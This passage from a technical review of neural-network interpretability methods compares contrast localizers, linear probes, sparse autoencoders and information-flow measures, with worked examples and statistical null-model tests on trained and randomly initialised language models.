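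Across the 67 phenomena, the researchers also found no significant relation between how consistently the contrast selected the same units and how much harm ablating those units did.

### Units for mathematics and other minds

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the method on 11 language models and 5 models that also process images. To locate theory-of-mind units, they compared activations on ten stories about false beliefs with activations on ten about outdated photographs. For mathematical units, they compared hard sums with easy ones. They zeroed the top 1% of units and, for comparison, a random 1% and the 1% with the lowest activation, then tested the models on published sets of questions.

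Zeroing the top units did not harm performance significantly more than zeroing the comparison units on any of the six question sets. On a set of mathematics problems, zeroing the low-activation units did significantly more harm than zeroing either the top or the random ones. On all three sets of social questions, zeroing the units located with arithmetic did more harm than zeroing those located with stories about beliefs.

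Twenty stories are a weak basis for choosing among the 131,072 units in a model with 32 layers of 4,096 units. Taking the top 1% always returns 1,310 units, even if there is no real difference in how any unit responds to the two kinds of story, so choosing a fixed share brings back the problem of multiple comparisons. Jamaa and colleagues themselves recommend larger and more varied sets of stimuli.

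Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, took this approach with 20 language models and 1,400 new stimuli, which GPT-5 wrote, modelled on published brain-imaging experiments. Some of the target and control items are very similar. In one story, a computer error turns a fair offer of money into an offer of 1 euro, and the other player angrily rejects it. The target question asks what that player believes about the offer, while the control question asks how much money the player ends up with. The researchers selected only units whose activity differed significantly between the two conditions after correction for multiple comparisons, and they selected at most 1% of all units.

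Averaged over all models and stimulus sets, zeroing these units lowered performance more than zeroing control units did, both on theory-of-mind questions and on questions about implied meaning, such as irony. But zeroing control units produced most of the same drop. The estimated effect on theory-of-mind questions was 0.25, only 0.06 larger than for the control units. If these estimates are in log-odds, as is normal for such statistical models, a language model with 75% accuracy would lose about 5 percentage points, only about 1 of them because of the choice of units. The difference from the control came mainly from three of the eight ways of locating units.

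The choice of control may have made the method look worse than it is. Tsvilodub and colleagues call their control units "least active", but they selected the units whose activity differed least between the two kinds of story. A unit with a value of 50 in both conditions would qualify, and zeroing it could damage everything the model does. The outlier objection would then apply to the control group, and the comparison would understate how much the located units matter. Controls chosen for low activation raise a related problem, because zeroing a value that is already near zero changes little unless later layers amplify it. The low-activation units that caused harm when zeroed in Jamaa and colleagues' experiment must therefore have been amplified by later layers or held larger values, positive or negative, during the test questions.

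More stimuli probably helped, but they can't be the whole explanation, since five of the eight localisers in the larger study did not reliably beat their controls. The grammar study's test was also easier, because it used the same kind of sentences to locate the units and to test them, whereas both studies of social reasoning tested the units on questions from other sources.

### Selecting units by their effects

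Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They used 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each unit in the feed-forward layers, they calculated

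$$(z'-z)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z},$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are its activations on the original and altered problems, and $m$ is how strongly the model prefers the original answer to the altered one. The first factor is a contrast, as in brain imaging. The second is a gradient, so a unit that later layers ignore gets a score of zero. The product approximates the result of activation patching without requiring a separate run for every unit.

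The researchers selected the top 0.1% of units for each task and replaced their activations with those from the altered problem. This lowered accuracy on other tasks in the same domain by 25.9% on average, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5%. Language units were the most specific: replacing their activations lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains. Social units had the weakest effect on their own domain, lowering accuracy by 7.9% there and by 2.0% elsewhere. Replacing the activations with zero or a mean gave similar results.

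Some of this specificity is expected, because the formal domain includes arithmetic problems in several formats. But less similar tasks, such as mathematics and computer code, also showed sharing. GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, showed a division between language and everything else, but no separate groups for the three kinds of reasoning. Han and colleagues take this as evidence that the groups reflect more than shared vocabulary.

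Hanna and colleagues had found a more mixed result in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it without the rest of the model. Circuits for two different grammatical or word-meaning tasks typically had an overlap of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, while circuits for one such task and one reasoning or knowledge task had an overlap of 0.11. By this measure, the models had no unified language network. Yet circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than reasoning tasks. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they differ in the size of the models, the tasks and the parts they compared.

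| Study | How it located units | Comparison | Replacement values | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kryvosheieva and colleagues | 500 sentence pairs per phenomenon | Random units | Zero, or one overall mean | Clear advantage for small sets of units |
| Jamaa and colleagues | 10 stories against 10; hard sums against easy ones | Random and low-activation units | Zero | No reliable advantage |
| Tsvilodub and colleagues | 1,400 stimuli across four sets | Units with the smallest difference | Zero | Small advantage, from three of eight localisers |
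| Han and colleagues | Estimated effect on the answer | Tasks in other domains | Value from the altered problem | Large advantage within each domain |

Given Han and colleagues' result, it is more likely that the contrast localisers failed on reasoning because a difference in activation is a poor way to find specialised units than because language models have no such units for reasoning.

### From an active region to a function

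Someone who sees a language region become active and concludes that a person is using language makes a reverse inference. A contrast measures how often a region is active when a function is in use. A reverse inference needs the opposite probability, that the function is in use when the region is active. Bayes' rule connects the two. If $F$ means that the function is in use and $A$ means that the region is active,

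$$P(F\mid A)=\frac{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)}{P(A\mid F)\,P(F)+P(A\mid\text{not }F)\,P(\text{not }F)}.$$

Suppose a set of units is active on 90% of the texts that require reasoning about beliefs and on 20% of all other texts. In a localiser with 1,000 texts, half of them about beliefs, the units are active on 450 belief texts and 100 others, so 82% of the texts that activate them require reasoning about beliefs. Now suppose only 5% of texts in everyday use require such reasoning. Out of 1,000 texts, the units are active on 45 belief texts and 190 others, and the figure falls to 19%. Nencka and colleagues' method of identifying subjects worked under favourable conditions like the localiser's, with a short list of equally common subjects.

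The inference is especially risky when a region serves several functions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this a central problem in interpreting brain scans. For example, one network in the human brain becomes more active during many kinds of difficult tasks, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and memory tests. Jamaa and colleagues' comparison of hard and easy sums imitates a standard way of locating this network. If language models have similar general-purpose units, it is less surprising that the "mathematical" units also affected answers to questions about beliefs.

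Ablation does not remove the problem, as the "Donkey Kong transistors" showed. When Tsvilodub and colleagues zeroed some of their theory-of-mind units, the models also became worse at entity tracking, which means tracking where objects are in a text. Many false-belief stories involve someone looking for an object in the wrong place, so the units may keep track of objects, which is useful for reasoning about beliefs but also for many other tasks.

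### Labels that depend on the dataset

Researchers often label a single unit by looking at the inputs that activate it most, so the label depends on which inputs they tried. If a unit responds to numbers, its strongest examples will be scores in a collection of sports reports and quantities in a cookbook. Researchers who used only one of these sources could choose a label that is convincing but too narrow.

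In 2021, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues described an "interpretability illusion" in BERT, an early language model. The activations of single units could misleadingly seem to encode a concept, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts.

In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how much labels change when the inputs vary by chance. They drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from one collection of images and labelled units of ResNet-50, an image classifier, separately on each sample. They reported a set of labels that together covered at least 95 of the 100 runs. The labelling method NetDissect was fairly stable and tended to give concrete labels, while CLIP-Dissect gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "fostering" and "bibliographic".

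Yan and colleagues also calculated how many images a reliable label requires. One common score, AUROC, is the probability that a unit responds more strongly to a random image with the concept than to a random image without it. If a fraction $\rho$ of the images show the concept, their bound guarantees an error of at most $r$, with probability $1-\delta$, for

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)r^2}$$

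images. An error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability requires about 3,000 images if half of them show the concept, but about 740,000 if one in a thousand does. Accuracy, the share of images on which the unit and the concept agree, needs far fewer images. But it is a poor guide to rare concepts, because a unit that never responds agrees with a one-in-a-thousand concept 99.9% of the time.

One simulated unit shows an extreme case of the base-rate problem. It responds to 90% of the images that contain a rare concept, but only 1.8% of the images it responds to contain that concept.

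Resampling one collection can't reveal the BERT illusion, because random samples from a set of sports reports contain only sports reports. Yan and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the right concept is on the list of candidates and that the images come from the relevant population. In their example, a chest X-ray model has a unit that seems to detect opaque areas in the lung but actually responds to a hospital's markings. If the markings and the disease nearly always occur together in the test images, the unit will get the same wrong label in every resample. Testing the label on images from another hospital would be better than repeatedly resampling the original ones.

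### Activation and contribution

Even a correct label describes only what a unit responds to. The unit's contribution to the output also depends on how later layers use its activation. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) discusses a simple measure of this contribution, the product of activation and gradient that HiResCAM computes at each position in a feature map. A unit with an activation of 10 and a gradient of 0.01 contributes 0.1, while one with an activation of 0.2 and a gradient of 5 contributes 1. A third unit with an activation of 8 and a gradient of −1 contributes −8, so it lowers the output despite being very active. An activation map would rank the first unit highest and the second lowest.

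For most of their experiments, Melander and colleagues used a more reliable version that averages the gradient over several steps between a baseline input and the actual one. They grouped the channels (feature maps) of ResNet-50 by patterns in their contributions, and separately by patterns in their activations. Removing channels by contribution group rather than activation group took fewer removals to abolish the network's ability to recognise a chosen class. Removing 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on black widow spiders and left recognition of other classes largely intact. Han and colleagues gained the same advantage by including the gradient in their scores.

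Very large activations in language models are another example of the difference between size and function. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) notes that changes to a model's design can greatly reduce these values with little or no harm to its language ability. This is compatible with Hanna and colleagues' warning, because a finished model can depend on large values that another model would learn to do without. In models of up to 290 million parameters, the paper tested a design with a separate channel for the answer. Large values still appeared on the first token and in the same few positions of its list of numbers. The paper concludes that the pattern probably has a function but does not establish what it is.

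A unit's measured contribution can also be close to zero even when the information it carries is important. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a unit that distinguishes function words, such as "the" and "of", from content words. Ablating it changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount. According to the paper, the effect was small because training had spread the distinction redundantly over many units. The paper recommends removing the whole direction that represents the distinction, a weighted combination of units, because ablating units one at a time understates the distinction's importance.

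## Probes and sparse autoencoders applied to untrained networks

A contrast examines units one at a time, so it can miss a distinction that training has spread over a layer. Probes and sparse autoencoders read all of a layer's units together, but they also produce good results on networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

### How a linear probe is trained

To build a probe for sentiment, a researcher runs labelled film reviews through a network and records one layer's activations for each review. If $x$ is the list of activations, a linear probe estimates the probability that the review is positive as

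$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}},$$

where $w\cdot x$ multiplies each activation by its own weight and adds up the products, and $b$ is a constant. The researcher adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the estimates fit the labels as closely as possible, without changing the network itself, and then measures the probe's accuracy on new reviews.

Pattern decoding in brain imaging follows the same steps, with the signals of many voxels or electrodes as $x$ and labels such as "face" and "house". *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the technique to neuroscience studies from 2003 onwards. Several machine-learning groups took it up in 2016. The technique is attractive because it is sensitive to differences that no single electrode can detect. As *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) illustrates, two electrodes may each respond too similarly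 to faces and houses to tell them apart, but a boundary drawn across both readings can separate them.

Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019) warn that decoders cannot in general serve as models of how the brain processes information, because they work in the wrong direction, from the activity a picture produces in the brain back to a label. Ivanova and colleagues recommend also training encoders, which predict the activations from the property of interest. An encoder can show how much of the activity that property explains, which a decoder cannot do because it ignores everything else in the activations.

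### Present, learned or used

People use probes to support three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The information is present | The probe beats chance on new inputs |
| Training put it there | The probe does better on the trained network than on untrained ones |
| The network uses it | Removing or altering the information changes the output |

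The claim that a layer contains certain information is weak. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer's, so it can't contain more information about the input than the previous layer did. A powerful enough probe can therefore decode from an early layer anything that can be decoded from a late one. Neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina", because the retina contains enough information to identify a face but does not recognise faces. John Hewitt and Percy Liang showed in 2019 that an overly powerful probe can even memorise random labels.

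Researchers often restrict themselves to linear probes for this reason. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a layer's activations, much as a later unit would, so its success suggests that the information is in a form the network could easily use. Ivanova and colleagues consider this a reasonable approximation, but note that most steps between layers are nonlinear, so the network may be able to use information that a linear probe misses.

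A probe may easily decode information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which Abhilasha Ravichander and colleagues inserted a property at random into half of the inputs, and probes could still decode it. The order of the two numbers in the toy network is a similar case.

### A large weight need not mark a signal

Once a probe works, it is tempting to read its weights as a map of where the information is. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with two recording channels why this can fail. Channel 1 picks up the signal of interest, $s$, together with a strong disturbance, $d$, such as the heartbeat. Channel 2 picks up only the disturbance:

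$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d.$$

The best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1, $x_1-x_2=s$, so its weights are 1 and −1. If $s=1$ and $d=5$, the channels are 6 and 5, and the decoder correctly returns 1. The two weights are equally large, even though channel 2 contains none of the signal and only serves to cancel the heartbeat.

A channel without any signal can get the larger weight. In another of their examples, channel 1 averages 1.5 in one condition and −1.5 in the other, while channel 2 has the same average in both. The noise in the two channels is correlated. The correlation with the condition is 0.83 for channel 1 alone and 0.04 for channel 2 alone. The best linear combination reaches 0.92, and it gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1.

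Haufe and colleagues derive a correction for linear decoders. If $\Sigma_x$ contains the covariances between all channels and $\hat s=w\cdot x$ is the decoder's output, the signal pattern is

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{var}(\hat s)}.$$

Each entry of $a$ is the covariance of one channel with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output. In the heartbeat example, the output is $s$. If $s$ and $d$ are independent, the output's covariance is $\operatorname{var}(s)$ with channel 1 and zero with channel 2, so $a=(1,0)$. The correction also gives a pattern proportional to $(1,0)$ in the example with weights 1 and 2. The weights and the pattern agree only if the channels are uncorrelated, which hardly ever happens in brain recordings and is just as unlikely in a network's layers.

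The correction is now in regular use. For example, *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of the brain before comparing regions. But the correction gives up part of the benefit of combining channels. Haufe and colleagues note that for decoders fitted by ordinary least squares, the resulting pattern is proportional to the covariance of each channel with the label, which an analyst could calculate one channel at a time. Combining channels therefore helps more with detecting information than with locating it.

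The pattern also doesn't show which channels the system needs. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses decoder weights to decide where to cut. If the brain itself computes $x_1-x_2$, as unit A in the toy network does, cutting channel 2 will do harm even though that channel carries no signal.

### Probes on random networks

To support the claim that training put the information there, a researcher needs to know how well the probe would do without training. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a significance test. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, $T_{\text{obs}}$. Then they build $B$ networks with random weights, train a new probe on each, and record the scores $T_1,\dots,T_B$. The p-value is

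$$\hat p=\frac{1+\#\{b: T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1},$$

where the symbol # counts the random networks that score at least as high as the real one. If 3 out of 100 do, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04. The added 1 counts the real network itself, because if it were just another random network, it would be equally likely to take any of the $B+1$ places in the ranking.

The smallest possible p-value is therefore $1/(B+1)$. With 20 random networks it is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the trained network has to beat all of them to reach the usual 5% level. With 100 it is about 0.0099, which is still too large for a Bonferroni correction across BERT's twelve layers. That correction requires a p-value of at most 0.05/12, or about 0.0042, and so at least 239 random networks. Comparing the trained network's best layer with the best layer of each random network requires fewer random networks, because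 it needs only one test.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* slightly overstates its case when it says that no false discoveries of the dead-salmon kind can remain if the null models have entirely new weights. At a threshold of 5%, up to one untrained network in twenty would still pass by chance.

The paper applies the test to three probing tasks, each with 100 random networks. In the sentiment task, the researchers averaged BERT's activations for each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than random guessing. However, no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of the random networks, although the later layers showed an upward trend.

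A probe can predict sentiment well from a random network because the network's activations still depend on the input words. A BERT model with random weights gives "dreadful" the same initial list of numbers each time the word occurs, and some of that survives the random layers. Averaging the activations over a sentence therefore leaves a trace of its words, and the probe can learn that the trace of "dreadful" goes with bad reviews even though the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

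The sentiment result is weak evidence that BERT learns nothing about sentiment. In each round of testing, the probe fit 768 weights to only 900 sentences, so it could easily overfit, which could hide a difference between the networks. A larger dataset would be a fairer test.

The second task was to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the activations for single tokens in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and their advantage was much smaller than their advantage over guessing. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings, the lists of numbers that tokens start with, and random layers do not destroy it.

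The third task tested a well-known claim that language models learn a map of the world. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated one of their experiments on Pythia-160M, using null models with the trained embeddings but random weights in all later layers. It measured the probes' success by $R^2$, the share of variation in the coordinates that a probe accounts for.

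The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. After the last random layer it was about 0.38, so the random layers had degraded the map but not erased it. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the final layers the difference was about 25 standard deviations. Such a difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can still be small. If the random networks' scores had a standard deviation of 0.002, an improvement of only 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations.

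The geography experiment suggests that the embeddings already contain a large part of the map and that later layers add comparatively little to what a linear probe can recover. It doesn't suggest that the map existed before training, because the embeddings are themselves trained. They probably come to reflect location because names of nearby places tend to occur in similar texts.

### What a sparse autoencoder looks for

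Unlike a probe, which requires someone to name the property in advance, a sparse autoencoder looks for features without labels. The method is based on the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a layer represents more features than it has units by giving each feature its own direction, with only a few features active at a time. This would explain why single units often respond to several unrelated things.

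The autoencoder has two parts. An encoder turns the activations $x$ into a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds $x$ from that list:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=b_{\text{dec}}+\sum_j z_j d_j.$$

Each $d_j$ is a direction in the layer, and $z_j$ is how strongly feature $j$ is active. Training minimises

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big],$$

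averaged over many inputs. The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature activations, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$ that sets how strongly training favours short descriptions. Some newer designs drop this penalty and simply keep the $k$ largest activations.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations (3, 4) as 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a penalty of 7λ, or as 5 × (0.6, 0.8), with a penalty of 5λ. Both reconstructions are exact, so training favors the one with the lower penalty, which uses a single feature. If the network had stored two separate facts, one on each unit, the single-feature reconstruction would misrepresent how the network stores them.

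Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data in different runs learn different features. A good score therefore can't show that the features from one run are the ones the network uses.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on several randomised versions of them. One version used the model's weights from before training. Two others replaced the trained weights with random ones of the same mean and variance, either throughout the model or everywhere except the embedding and unembedding layers. As a control, they gave the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that two occurrences of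 the same word had unrelated inputs.

Tens of thousands of features are too many to label by hand, so another language model usually labels them. Here, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder, based on texts that activated them. It then used each description to predict whether the marked tokens in a text were the ones that had activated the feature. These predictions were scored by AUROC, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

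For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, features from the trained and randomised versions had overlapping scores, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the activations of randomised models about as well as those of trained ones in many settings. Heap and colleagues got similar results for two models when they trained the autoencoders on ten times as much text. In the smallest models, however, features from the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than those from the trained versions.

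The features differed more between models than their scores did. In layer 12 of the model with its initial weights, one feature responded to "trainers" whether the word meant sports coaches, shoes or training devices, while a feature in layer 8 of the trained model responded to phrases about economic development. Some labels also described their features poorly. In a model with random weights throughout, a feature responded to "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting firm, but its label described people or organisations with authority over something.

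To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. If a share $p_t$ of a feature's total activation falls on token $t$, its entropy is

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t.$$

A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. The average entropy rose in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

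Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and good label scores, meaning that they responded to many different words but still had a describable theme. High entropy alone is not a sign of quality, since the control had it throughout. An average label score does not distinguish these features from those that respond to a single word, which are easy to describe and score just as well.

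Two earlier comparisons favoured trained networks more clearly. Trenton Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that label scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones. Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from a trained chess model than from a random one. Heap and colleagues suggest that language differs from chess because a concept such as "serendipitous" is both rare and tied to a particular word. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the same way.

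### Randomising the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used trained language models but randomised part of the autoencoder. They first tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data with known features. Each data point had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 of the 3,200 features the autoencoders had to learn.

When all the features were equally common, three of the four designs accounted for about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (one found 3 of 3,200). The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version with common and rare features, all four accounted for about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones.

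An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its input well without finding the right features, but TopK's success shows that this failure isn't inevitable. Heap and colleagues used TopK autoencoders for most of their experiments, so the poor results of the other three designs don't directly explain what they found.

For real activations, mainly from Google's Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with three kinds of restriction:

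- A frozen decoder keeps its random feature directions, and only the encoder learns.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training can adjust only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- A soft-frozen decoder can change its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. It explained 79% of the variance with one design, compared with 85% for ordinary autoencoders, and its average label score with another design was 0.88, compared with 0.90. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that good scores on the usual measures don't prove that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

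The near-match is less damaging than it sounds, because a soft-frozen decoder is far from random. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position can turn by 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that was originally at right angles to it. Two random directions in a layer with thousands of units are almost always nearly at right angles, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The encoder can also learn when each feature should be active, which is what the labels describe.

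The stricter versions did clearly worse on several measures. The share of variance explained fell to 58% with a frozen decoder and 60% with a frozen encoder, and only about 30% of the frozen encoder's features had label scores above 0.7. Training the autoencoder made a substantial difference on most of these measures.

The exception was a test of whether the single best feature for a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, can identify that concept. In one setting, accuracy was 0.70 for both ordinary autoencoders and those with frozen decoders, and 0.65 for those with frozen encoders. Guessing would give 0.50. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its 73,728 features will match almost any concept by chance.

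### Choosing what to randomise

Defenders of these methods can argue that a random network still preserves structure from its input. Suppose the activations entering a layer are a sparse combination of features, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. A random weight matrix $W$ turns them into $Wx=(WD)z$. The directions change, but the same few features are active, so an autoencoder that finds them has described the network correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this possibility, and an earlier title of their paper was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*.

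Heap and colleagues also tested whether random networks create sparse structure themselves. A small random network with a ReLU step produced outputs that could be sparsely reconstructed even when its inputs were Gaussian noise. Some of the apparent features in random transformers may therefore come from the architecture, though Heap and colleagues leave open how many.

Different null models keep different parts of this structure, so the right choice depends on the claim.

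| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score than the null model supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The identity of the words and the architecture | Training added something |
| Trained embeddings, random later layers | Whatever the embeddings encode | Training the later layers added something |
| Random rotation of a layer's activations | Everything a linear probe can read | Single units are special, beyond the directions they form together |
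| Fresh noise for every token | Almost nothing about the text | The method responds to the text at all |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations among the options that need little compute, but they are useless for testing a linear probe's accuracy. Rotating the probe's weights in the same way as the activations gives exactly the same predictions. Rotations do help test claims about single units, because they mix the units together.

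If a probe does no better on a trained network than on a random one, that result also doesn't show whether the trained network uses the information. A translation model needs information about which words are in a sentence, but a random network preserves that information too. A probe for word identity might do equally well on both, even though removing the information would ruin the translation.

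### Intervening on directions and features

An experimenter can test whether a network uses the information a probe reads by removing that information and checking whether the network's output changes. Yanai Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021 and called it amnesic probing. Mario Giulianelli and colleagues had earlier used probes to alter how a language model tracked grammatical agreement.

In the heartbeat example, the result depends on how the signal is removed. With $s=1$ and $d=5$, the channels read (6, 5). Without the signal, they would read (5, 5). The obvious method is to delete the component of the activations along the probe's weights, (1, −1), which leaves (5.5, 5.5). The probe now returns zero, as it would without the signal, but the signal still affects both channels, so a later layer could pick up part of it. Training a second probe and deleting its direction as well would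 remove the rest of the signal, but also all of $d$. Subtracting the probe's output along the signal pattern, (1, 0), gives the correct (5, 5).

If cleanly removing information from a layer changes the output, the network depends on that information, but not necessarily at that layer. Ivanova and colleagues note that removing part-of-speech information from an early layer will harm a model even if it only processes parts of speech several layers later.

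Experimenters can intervene on an autoencoder's features in the same way. In the RAVEL test, Korznikov and colleagues replace some of the features for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo" and convert the result back into activations. A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. Ordinary autoencoders of one design scored 0.72 to 0.74, while those with frozen decoders scored 0.57 to 0.62 and one with a frozen encoder scored 0.63.

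Random directions did surprisingly well partly because the test includes a separate training step that chooses which features to swap. With tens of thousands to choose from, this step can probably assemble a workable edit from features that mean little individually. A successful edit shows that the chosen features together affect the answer, which a label can't show, but it doesn't show that each feature is a unit the network itself uses.

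Sparse autoencoders can also be tested on practical tasks, since features that match what the network uses ought to be useful for monitoring or changing it. Korznikov and colleagues cite several studies from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on such tasks or generalised badly. Others report success. For example, the interpretability company Goodfire described in 2025 how the technology company Rakuten uses probes on autoencoder features to detect personal information. Such a detector needs only features that carry the information, so it can work well even if the network doesn't use what it detects.

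## Measuring information flow without intervening

A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not which connections brought it there. Flow measures are meant to trace that route from recordings alone. The Granger causality map of the microprocessor was one attempt. Even with perfect recordings, Granger causality estimates only whether one part influences another, not what information that influence carries.

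### Following a message

*Information Flow in Computational Systems* (Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover, 2020) defines flow relative to a message $M$, a variable the experimenter chooses, such as which tool appears in a picture. It models a brain or a computer as nodes that send signals along connections at each time step. Its main requirement is that if no connection carries information about $M$ at one step, none may carry any later.

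The simplest definition uses mutual information, $I(M;X)$, which measures how many bits a signal $X$ reveals about $M$ on average. Under this definition, a connection carries information about $M$ whenever the mutual information between its signal and $M$ is above zero. An example shows why this fails. Node A holds $M$, the result of a fair coin toss, and node C holds $Z$, the result of another coin toss. C sends $Z$ to node B, and A sends B the value $M$ XOR $Z$, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

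| $M$ | $Z$ | $M$ XOR $Z$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The four rows are equally likely. Seeing only that $Z$ is 0 leaves the first and third rows, so $M$ could still be 0 or 1. Seeing only that $M$ XOR $Z$ is 0 leaves the first and last rows, and $M$ could again be either. Each connection alone reveals nothing about $M$, but the two signals together determine it. Under the simple definition, no information about $M$ would flow along either connection to B, even though $M$ can be recovered there.

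Venkatesh and colleagues instead say that a connection $E$ carries information about $M$ if there is some set $S$ of other connections at the same step, possibly empty, for which

$$I(M;X(E)\mid X(S))>0.$$

This expression measures how much the signal on $E$ reveals about $M$ to someone who knows the signals on $S$. The signal $M$ XOR $Z$ reveals one bit about $M$ to someone who knows $Z$, and $Z$ reveals one bit about $M$ to someone who knows $M$ XOR $Z$, so both connections count as carrying information about $M$.

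The definition must leave the choice of $S$ open. Allowing only one other connection in $S$ would not be enough if A masked $M$ with two random bits that reached B separately. Always including all the other connections would fail if a third one carried a copy of $M$ XOR $Z$, because the copy and $Z$ together already reveal $M$. With a free choice of $S$, the definition can always trace the message along an unbroken path from input to output.

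However, the trail can include side branches. If C also keeps a private copy of $Z$, the definition counts that copy as carrying information about $M$, even though C never had access to $M$ and nobody uses the copy. So even a perfectly measured flow can include connections that don't affect the output.

### Comparing flow with the effect of pruning

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, tested how often this matters in practice. They measured flows in small trained networks, then pruned connections (set their weights to zero) and checked whether those with the largest flows mattered most. For a unit $V$ and an outgoing connection $E$ with weight $w$, they defined the size of the flow as

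$$F_M(V)=\max_S I(M;X(V)\mid X(S)),\qquad F_M(E)=|w|\,F_M(V),$$

where $S$ is now a set of units in the same layer. To estimate the information, they trained classifiers, much like probes, to guess $M$ from the activations. If $M$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and a classifier guesses it correctly 90% of the time, the activations contain at least 0.53 bits about it.

Multiplying by the weight is a rule of thumb, as they acknowledge, and it fails the harmless-change test. Rescaling unit A of the toy network tenfold would divide the measured flow on its outgoing connection by ten, because the weight is the only term in the formula that changes.

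They tracked two messages. One was the true label, which the network should predict. The other was a protected attribute, such as sex, which should not influence the prediction. They used three datasets:

- In the synthetic data, two of three features were informative about the label for only one of two groups.
- The census data came from the United States in 1994, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers selected 10,600 people so that about two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women had high incomes.
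- The MNIST task was to tell 4s and 9s from 5s and 8s, with odd or even as the "protected attribute".

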